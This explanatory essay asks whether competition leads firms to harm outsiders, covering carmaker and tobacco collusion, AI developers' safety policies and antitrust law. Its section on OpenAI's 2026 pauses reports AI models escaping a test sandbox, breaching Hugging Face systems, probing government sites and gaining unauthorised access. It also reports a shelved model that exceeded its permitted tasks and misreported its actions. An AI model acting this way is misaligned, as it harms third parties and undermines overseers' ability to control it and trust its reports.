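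### Who gains from the harm, and who can see it

Competition tended to hurt outsiders when the customer gained from the harm. The driver avoided a repair bill, the borrower paid less interest and the car buyer got a livelier engine, so a firm that refused to cause the harm risked losing the sale. Customers gained nothing when a bank overpaid men, so the bank could stop without losing any of them.

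Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference. Pay discrimination is also hard to see, but competition reduced it because the bank bore the cost whether or not anybody noticed. Visibility matters most when the customer gains from the harm, because someone outside the sale then has to detect and stop it. Factory pollution fits this pattern only loosely. Buyers may well gain from cheap, dirty production, but plants have to report their toxic releases to a public register, which neighbours and regulators can act on. Plants supply the figures themselves, so some of the improvement could also be under-reporting.

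Occasional inspections may not be enough. New York audited its garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet garages with more rivals were still more lenient with older cars. For newer cars, the rule that made cheating harder removed almost all of this difference, even though garages had just as many rivals and customers wanted a pass just as much. A similar safeguard for AI would be a safety test that neither the developer nor a paid auditor could easily manipulate. Without one, competition is more likely to reduce harms that waste a developer's own money, such as inefficient electricity use, than harms that its users enjoy or never notice.

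## Industries in which rival firms shifted harm onto outsiders together

New York's garages passed dirty cars because each feared losing drivers to the others. Rival firms can also harm outsiders by agreement while still competing for customers. In the 1950s and 1960s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler competed hard on price, styling and engine power, but according to the US Justice Department, they had agreed not to compete on reducing smog from their cars.

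### The American carmakers and smog

Smog had stung people's eyes in Los Angeles since the early 1940s. In the 1950s the biochemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced it largely to car exhaust, which sunlight turns into ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. Few buyers had a reason to pay extra for pollution controls, because they would still have breathed everyone else's fumes.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers (American Motors was the fourth) and their trade association. Fifteen states brought a suit of their own in 1970 on much the same facts. The complaint in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) sets out what the states believed the firms had agreed from 1953 onwards:

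- to develop pollution controls jointly, with no competition between them;
- to appraise other inventors' patents together, and to insist that an inventor who licensed one carmaker offer the rest equally good terms;
- to install new equipment only on a date that all of them had accepted;
- to limit publicity about their research.

One of the alleged delays concerned a cheap part. Some unburned fuel leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase below, and for decades cars vented it onto the road. This leak caused about a quarter of a car's pollution. Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a popular history of the case, quotes an engineer who saw Studebaker demonstrate a remedy in about 1936, little more than a copper tube that carried the gases back into the engine to burn. General Motors fitted a version to its 1961 cars for California. The states alleged that carmakers could have installed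 it nationwide on 1962 models, and that at least some were willing to, but that the firms agreed to wait until 1963.

The plaintiffs in *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a federal appeals ruling from the Ninth Circuit, alleged three motives for the firms' agreement. First, pollution controls would raise the price of a car without attracting buyers. Second, the first firm to perfect a device might win exclusive contracts to supply governments. Third, once a device worked, legislators might require every firm to fit it. The second and third motives make sense only if competition could have produced a working device. Private drivers would not choose a car for being cleaner, but governments might, and an agreement removed the risk that one firm would pursue their contracts.

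Ford came close to breaking with the other carmakers in 1957, when it showed the press an early exhaust-cleaning device. According to Pop History Dig, the others rebuked it for departing from their common position. In 1964 S. Smith Griswold, who ran Los Angeles County's air pollution agency, complained that ten years of joint research had mainly guaranteed that no manufacturer would "break ranks".

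The carmakers denied all of this. They said they had pooled their research to make faster progress, and Time's *Autos* column pointed out in 1969 that the federal government had encouraged them to work together. Their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, told the judge he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem. General Motors' *Separate Appendix*, which the carmakers later gave the Supreme Court, includes a commendation for their part in California's emissions programme.

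No court decided which account was right. A grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). But a 1968 Justice Department memo, which a congressman made public in 1971, had recommended criminal charges.

### How the delay on exhaust controls ended

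By the time the government sued, a California law and new competitors had ended one part of the delay. The law required exhaust controls on new cars starting one year after the state approved two devices, which gave companies that didn't make cars a reason to invent a device. Four such companies had spent about $20 million, according to Time's *Autos* column. In June 1964 the state approved all four of their devices, so every 1966 model would need one.

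Ford had said it could not be ready before the 1967 models, but in August the carmakers announced that they would meet the 1966 deadline. They adjusted their own engines, an approach Chrysler had known about since 1957, and bought none of the approved devices. The newcomers that made those devices lost their market, but they had made it impossible to argue that the technology did not exist. They would hardly have entered without the law, because drivers weren't asking for exhaust controls, and the law would not have taken effect if nobody had produced a device.

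The federal case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine. They had to license their existing pollution-control patents free of charge, and they could no longer agree to delay equipment, share confidential research on it or jointly tell regulators what they could achieve. According to State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), Attorney General John Mitchell had defended the settlement by saying that a trial might take ten years.

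The bans on swapping research and on joint statements to regulators were due to lapse after ten years unless the government asked to extend them. By 1981 the Justice Department had agreed to drop the decree. The judge withdrew his approval of that deal, but only because the department had skipped legally required steps, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

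The people who had breathed the smog got very little from antitrust law. The district court refused to let Los Angeles County, New York and others join the government's case. Farmers then sued over damaged crops, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1973 that they could not claim damages because the alleged conspiracy had targeted the market for pollution-control equipment, in which they did no business.

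The states could still ask for court orders, and they sought one requiring the carmakers to fit controls to cars already on the road. They lost in 1976. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), the court reasoned that the order would serve no purpose of antitrust law, because the plaintiffs had conceded that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense".

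Emissions law did much more for outsiders than competition among carmakers did. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* credits the state's tough standards and the federal Clean Air Act of 1970 with introducing the catalytic converter, which removes most of the harmful gases from exhaust.

### The European emissions cartel

Forty years after the American settlement, three German carmakers made an agreement about the tanks that hold AdBlue, a urea solution that diesel cars spray into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A larger dose removes more of these gases but empties the tank sooner. For example, a car with a 16-litre tank that uses a litre every 1,000 kilometres can go 16,000 kilometres between refills. If its maker raises the dose by half, a refill lasts less than 11,000 kilometres, and the owner may have to top up between services. By fitting a bigger tank,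 a maker could sell a cleaner car that didn't need more frequent refills.

The European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had coordinated the sizes of their tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also told one another how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use, so each could be fairly sure that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reprints the Commission's announcement, in which Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, stressed that the companies already had the cleaner technology.

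Unlike the American carmakers, all three acknowledged taking part. Volkswagen agreed to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The companies said that smaller tanks were meant to make refilling convenient for customers, as CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reports. BMW also objected that the Commission had treated a technical discussion much like a price-fixing cartel. That objection had some basis, because the case was new. DieselNet describes the decision as the first in the EU to rest solely on a restriction of technical development, and Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case* notes that the Commission reduced the fines by 20%. But convenience explains only part of the conduct. The Commission accepted that the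 firms could agree on a standard filler neck, which makes refilling easier without limiting how well any car cleans its exhaust.

The size of the harm is unknown. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met or exceeded the legal limits, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) adds that nothing suggested the firms had coordinated test-cheating software like Volkswagen's. The coordination had stopped in 2014, three years before the Commission opened its case, so the fines did not end it.

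In both car cases, the firms hurt outsiders by suppressing competition. More competition over crankcase tubes or AdBlue tanks would probably have meant cleaner air. This is consistent with the finding that carmakers with closer rivals exceeded emission limits more often. Competition can give a firm an incentive to cheat on a standard as well as to beat it, and the agreements removed only the incentive to beat it.

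### The tobacco companies and second-hand smoke

Cigarette makers worked together mainly to control what the public believed. In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of rival American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next month the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they promised to put people's health above every other consideration and to pay for research through a joint committee. For decades they used that committee and similar bodies to insist that nobody had proved smoking caused disease.

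The 1954 statement addressed customers, and non-smokers became important to the industry later. In 1978 the Roper polling firm warned the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying group, that people might accept what a smoker did to himself but not what he did to others. Roper called this the most dangerous threat the industry had yet faced.

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer up to about twice as often as those married to non-smokers. Tobacco companies attacked the study in public, although a memo by a Brown & Williamson lawyer recorded that two of the industry's own consultants thought it was correct. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for studies that drew attention to other sources of indoor pollution. The US Centers for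 Disease Control and Prevention estimates that second-hand smoke kills about 41,000 non-smoking American adults a year.

The same companies competed hard for smokers. Philip Morris overtook R. J. Reynolds as the largest American cigarette maker in 1983, largely thanks to Marlboro. Competition even produced a cigarette that might have helped bystanders. In 1988 R. J. Reynolds test-marketed Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it and gave off much less smoke, but smokers disliked the taste and the company withdrew it within months. More competition would therefore probably have helped non-smokers less than it would have helped people in Los Angeles. Premier spoiled the taste that smokers were paying for, whereas a crankcase tube cost drivers a few dollars and left the car as pleasant to drive.

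The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that they had conspired for half a century to deceive the public, including about second-hand smoke. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. These findings are much firmer than the allegations about smog because they rest on a full trial and a huge collection of internal documents.

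The penalty was still mild. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court held in 2005 that this law allows only orders to prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, including one about second-hand smoke. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in late 2017.

By then, smoking bans had done much to protect non-smokers. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988, and cities and states gradually extended bans to offices, restaurants and bars. A 1998 settlement between the largest tobacco companies and 46 states closed the industry's joint research and lobbying bodies.

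### Why Liggett and Daimler broke ranks

Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette companies, did not sign the 1954 statement, though it later joined the companies' common effort. By the mid-1990s it had only about 2% of the American market. In 1996 it became the first cigarette company to settle with state governments. In 1997 it publicly acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and it gave the states internal documents about the industry's joint legal strategy.

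Legal pressure explains Liggett's decision to settle and admit that cigarettes kill better than competition for smokers does. No smoker was likely to switch to Liggett because of that admission. But the company was so small that one lost case might have bankrupted it. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to gain control of RJR Nabisco, the parent of R. J. Reynolds, and a settlement that could cover a merged company would have made his bid more attractive. The 1998 settlement later rewarded Liggett by letting it sell about 1.65% of the country's cigarettes without the payments its larger rivals had to make.

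Fear of lawsuits can also harm outsiders and customers, as an earlier episode shows. In the 1970s Liggett developed a cigarette containing palladium that caused fewer tumours in mice. Liggett's small market share gave it a strong commercial reason to sell a safer product, but it never did. James Mold, who had led the research, testified that the company's lawyers feared that selling the cigarette would amount to admitting that Liggett's other cigarettes were dangerous.

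Daimler reported the emissions cartel in response to the EU's leniency rule, under which the first member to report a cartel can escape the fine altogether and those that come forward later get only a reduction. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) reports that Volkswagen also applied for leniency and that BMW settled after arguing its case. These companies had already seen the rule work in a case against a lorry cartel. In 2016 the Commission fined Daimler about €1 billion for its part in that cartel, while Volkswagen's subsidiary MAN paid nothing because it had reported it.

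Leniency does use rivalry, because each firm worries that another will report first and so tries to reach the regulator before it. But the law creates that incentive, which works only if the conduct is illegal and the fine is large. Daimler reported the conduct to the Commission rather than winning customers with a cleaner car. Ford came closest in these cases to breaking an agreement through its product, with its 1957 device, but it then went back to cooperating with its rivals.

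### What three famous cases can support

These cases are famous because somebody uncovered them. Agreements that stayed secret left no court record, and neither did those that collapsed early because a firm saw more profit in selling the cleaner product. The cases prove that fierce rivals can cooperate against outsiders for years, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more in industries with few firms. The studies of garages, stations and factories are better evidence of what is typical because they covered whole industries.

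It is also hard to know what would have happened without the agreements. The smog-control firms might have moved slowly anyway, since few drivers wanted to pay for the controls. The states' claim that the crankcase part was delayed by a year is specific enough to be plausible, but nobody tested it at trial.

Agreements between rivals can also protect outsiders. The journalist Felicity Barringer describes a deal that Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached with California in 2019. They accepted an average of about 51 miles per gallon by 2026, which was less than the state's existing rule required, while the federal government wanted to weaken the standards much further. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies and closed it in 2020 without taking action.

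### What the same pattern would look like among AI developers

Suppose four developers could each put a hidden mark in AI-generated images that lets websites detect fakes. If they secretly agreed that none would introduce it before a certain date, they would be doing what the states accused the carmakers of doing. The same would be true if they agreed to test for dangerous abilities no more thoroughly than the law required. A promise by all four to add the mark by a certain date would be different, because it would set a minimum and leave each free to compete by adding the mark sooner.

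AI developers would be following the tobacco pattern if what they said together differed from what they knew. They might jointly pay for research meant to cast doubt on a harm that their own staff had confirmed, or tell legislators that a safeguard was impossible when their engineers had it working. Joint lobbying against a law would not be enough to show this pattern, since companies may sincerely think the law is bad, and neither would a shared organisation. Several leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and the carmakers' association also described its work as joint research on a public problem. Judging such a group would require checking whether members remained free to do more than the group had agreed, and whether any were pressured for doing so.

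Four AI developers with equally weak filters might not have an agreement. Each might simply fear losing customers, as the garages did. If the developers had agreed not to strengthen their filters, breaking up the agreement could help outsiders, but if competition kept the filters weak, more competition would not help. The two situations could look the same from outside for years. In the tobacco industry, internal documents settled the question after they came out through lawsuits and a company that changed sides.

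## How AI developers' safety commitments have fared under competition

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI developers publish some of the relevant documents themselves. A safety commitment is a developer's published promise about tests, safeguards or conditions for stopping development. Some developers also state what they may do if their rivals are less careful. Most commitments concern disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks, which would harm outsiders as well as customers.

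### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The protections required depended on how dangerous a model was. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to make its misuse filters hard to evade and protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from criminal hackers.

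Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if those protections weren't ready, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If these were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if theft was the danger, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

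A footnote made all of this conditional. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

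On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits Anthropic to taking the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused and its rivals did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

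Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including the filters against biological weapons. The change affects future models. At higher levels of danger, the old policy required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now only recommends such security to the industry. In return, it promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

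### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic did not give up the idea of delay altogether. An appendix to version 3.0 covers models that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it makes two promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
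- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

It also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic could do so at similar or lower cost, though that effort would not necessarily include a delay. The appendix is still listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

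A crowded market makes both promises to delay less likely to apply. A clear lead is harder to hold against several strong rivals, and the other promise does not apply if even one rival is careless. Suppose each competitor has an 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them can is 80% with one competitor, but only 41% (0.8 to the fourth power) with four. Neither promise applies in a close race that includes a careless developer, which is probably when outsiders would most want somebody to slow down.

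Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept much of it. They had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break. They also value the risk reports, which cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, while admitting high risk in a report and justifying going ahead will draw less of either. They worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency, and they note that Anthropic still mostly assesses itself.

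They add that if competition really does keep any company from acting alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. This seems right, because a company that says competition prevents it from protecting outsiders has given a strong argument for a rule that binds its competitors too.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. If the company can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, its *Preparedness Framework* allows it to adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must announce the change, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of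 the framework singled out the clause allowing these adjustments.

The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on how weak the careless rival's safeguards are. If safeguards were scored out of ten and a rival's score dropped to two, OpenAI could go from eight to three and still meet the condition.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

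Both Anthropic's old footnote and OpenAI's clause rest on the idea that a company adds little danger if others are already dangerous. This depends on the kind of harm. If one model will already give a terrorist full instructions for a weapon, a second model that does the same probably changes little. But each developer can cause its own accidents. In the earlier example of five firms that each had a 1% chance of causing one, a firm that doubled its own chance would raise the total risk by only about one percentage point. If all five did this, the total would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out only if the company included other firms' likely responses in its estimate of that risk.

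These texts show that developers expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards and have reserved the option to relax them, but not that any developer has lowered a working safeguard because of a rival.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Three weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the leading companies as united behind the letter and its language of "pacing", although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The employees would have had less reason to write to a government if they thought their own employer could safely slow down alone. Even so, a signature commits a company to very little, and the letter asks for the means to slow down later.

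### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's actions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In July, OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, of the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

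OpenAI reported that these steps brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On 7 August it had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to count as a "critical" danger under its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed one of its own models for that reason.

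The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, at first only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best model, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the second pause in three months.

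During this second pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it reported truthfully what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any such training run at the frontier.

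### Why OpenAI held back

Incidents explain the training pauses better than rivalry does. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons, and the restrictions came immediately after the breach. The breach also harmed another company, so OpenAI would have been held responsible for a repeat.

A written commitment may have helped. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for any model with "critical" abilities during development as well as before release, so continuing as before would have broken a published rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so both that rule and the clause about less careful rivals may change.

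Competition could also have encouraged caution, through staff and investors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and researchers who can easily find work at a rival have leverage over their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and another breach would have been hard to explain to investors. If these pressures mattered, they were a small race to the top, in which companies raise their standards because those that lag lose staff or reputation. Freedman also thought market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

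The shelved model is weaker evidence about outsiders, because its faults would have hurt customers first. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and files doesn't want the agent to open other applications without permission and then misreport what it did, so competition for customers gives a developer a reason to hold such a model back. A model that served customers perfectly and endangered only outsiders would be a harder test. Cancelling the model was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI still had plenty to sell. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that same month. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

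On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause. The two companies faced much the same market, so competition alone can't explain why only one of them stopped some of its work. The incidents differed, though. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, but only after staff mistakenly connected them to the internet.

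The pauses refute the claim that no leading developer can ever stop while its rivals continue. But none of this refutes the race models, which make the weaker prediction that developers will take too little caution. The two-week pause was much shorter than the years of delay that Gan's common rule would produce, and OpenAI claimed afterward that its model was better than its closest rival's.

### When developers copy a stricter rival

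Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would imitate its safety policy. In its announcement of the policy's version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted such frameworks since 2023. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in their laws.

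Rivalry is only one possible reason for the imitation, because governments were asking for the same thing. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Once laws require a framework, publishing one is weak evidence that competition works. Writing a framework is also much easier than obeying one that requires a pause, so the easiest part may have spread fastest. Imitation can also weaken commitments, which is why Williams and Freund worry about who will copy version 3.0.

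More recently, in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. They can also publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

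The order of events looks like a race to the top, but both companies may instead have been responding to the summer's incidents, after which neither could easily ask the public to take its word. Anthropic had said in February that it was already piloting outside review, and OpenAI probably needed more than a month to negotiate with four organisations. Documents showing when OpenAI's talks began would help distinguish between the two explanations.

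Whatever the motive, embedded evaluators could benefit outsiders more than most of the written promises do, because buyers and neighbours can't see inside a developer's laboratory. But evaluators could become less reliable if they compete for developers' business, as credit rating agencies did when they competed for the borrowers who paid them. Anthropic's policy is intended to avoid this problem in its formal outside reviews by excluding organisations that have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation.

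### What 272 experts expected

Experts have also tried to estimate how much danger the race adds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously gave ratings and reasons, read one another's reasoning, and could revise their answers. This method reduces the influence of famous experts and clears up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding.

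The list had 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of those within their expertise, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for the years 2025 to 2030. A rating of 5 meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts considered one future in which companies and governments took no new measures against AI's risks and another in which they took practical, cost-effective measures.

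| Risk | Average severity with no new measures | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, tied for the highest severity. Its rating also fell by the largest proportion, more than half, when the experts imagined practical measures. They may have thought a race easier to restrain than the spread of weapons technology, though they were not asked what measures they had in mind.

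The result can't show whether competition causes carelessness, because the description the experts read already defined the risk as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. They were estimating how bad such a race would be. They rated the concentration of power almost exactly as severe as racing, with margins of error that overlap almost completely, so the survey is no reason to prefer one developer to several. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, centralised power came second and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. The percentages are also averages of personal judgments, and a loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths.

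The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", a group that includes members of the public and workers subject to AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to developers and governments, and little to affected stakeholders. Because developers create risks that fall on others, Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action by developers will be enough.

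The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar view. It lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI's risks and warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of safety. It too summarises expert judgment and doesn't measure how many safeguards have been lost because of competition.

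### Why a company's own explanation is weak proof

Anthropic's statement in version 3.0 is the clearest case of a developer blaming competition for a weaker promise. The explanation is more credible because Anthropic had already given it in the 2025 footnote, so the company did not invent it to excuse the change. Anthropic also lost some trust by announcing the change.

But almost any company would rather say that its rivals left it no choice than that it found a promise too expensive. Anthropic also gave other reasons, most of which would have applied to a developer with no rivals. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.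 The federal government had lost interest in safety rules. Some of the strongest security measures weren't yet possible for any company. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Competition may still have been decisive. When a safeguard is not yet possible, a developer can wait for it or go ahead without it, and a developer with rivals loses more by waiting. But a monopolist would also lose revenue by waiting, and Anthropic's documents do not show how much of the decision was due to rivals and how much to the wish to keep growing.

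A better test would compare conduct before and after competition changed, as the studies of garages and banks did. Suppose a developer tested its models for 60 days before each release, then cut this to 40 days after a rival overtook it. Some of the cut might reflect better tools that made testing faster for everyone. If another developer, whose position had not changed, went from 60 days to 50 over the same period, competition would plausibly account for about 10 of the 20 days cut. It would also matter which tests the first developer cut. If it kept the tests that catch errors customers complain about but shortened those for biological weapons, its attempt to catch up would have put outsiders at greater risk.

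Such a study would be hard to do because there are only a few leading developers, and their models and risks change with every release. It would also need internal records of what each company tested and for how long. Embedded evaluators could collect these records more easily than anyone else outside the companies.

Anthropic's promise about having a clear lead offers another test of whether rivals are what keeps it from slowing down. If they are, the company should slow down when it is that far ahead and cannot yet show that its model is safe. If it went ahead anyway, competition would look much more like an excuse. For now, Anthropic itself decides whether it has that lead.

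## Whether antitrust law lets AI rivals agree to protect outsiders

A developer that would lose too much by slowing down alone could ask its rivals to slow down too. In a mid-2026 essay about AI that designs its own successors, the Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that each developer could verify. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. US antitrust law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is such an agreement, even if it makes outsiders safer.

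### Whose losses count in court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract does that to some degree, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Some kinds of agreement are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", so rivals who fix prices or divide up customers lose in court even if their prices were fair.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by making possible a product none of them could have built alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

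Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly judged harm by what happens to buyers, an approach called the consumer welfare standard. The legal scholar Robert Bork popularised it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and the Supreme Court cited his book a year later when it called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription".

Besides consumers, courts protect people who sell to colluding firms, so engineers could sue AI developers that agreed to hold down salaries. But a woman shown in an AI-generated fake image neither buys from the developer nor sells to it, and her injury is not a loss of competition. The farmers who sued over smog-damaged crops lost for much the same reason.

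### The engineers who would not discuss their fees

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. A town that wanted a bridge therefore could not compare engineers' prices before choosing one. The society argued that bidding would tempt engineers to produce hasty, dangerous designs. This argument concerned outsiders, because most people who cross a bridge did not hire its designer.

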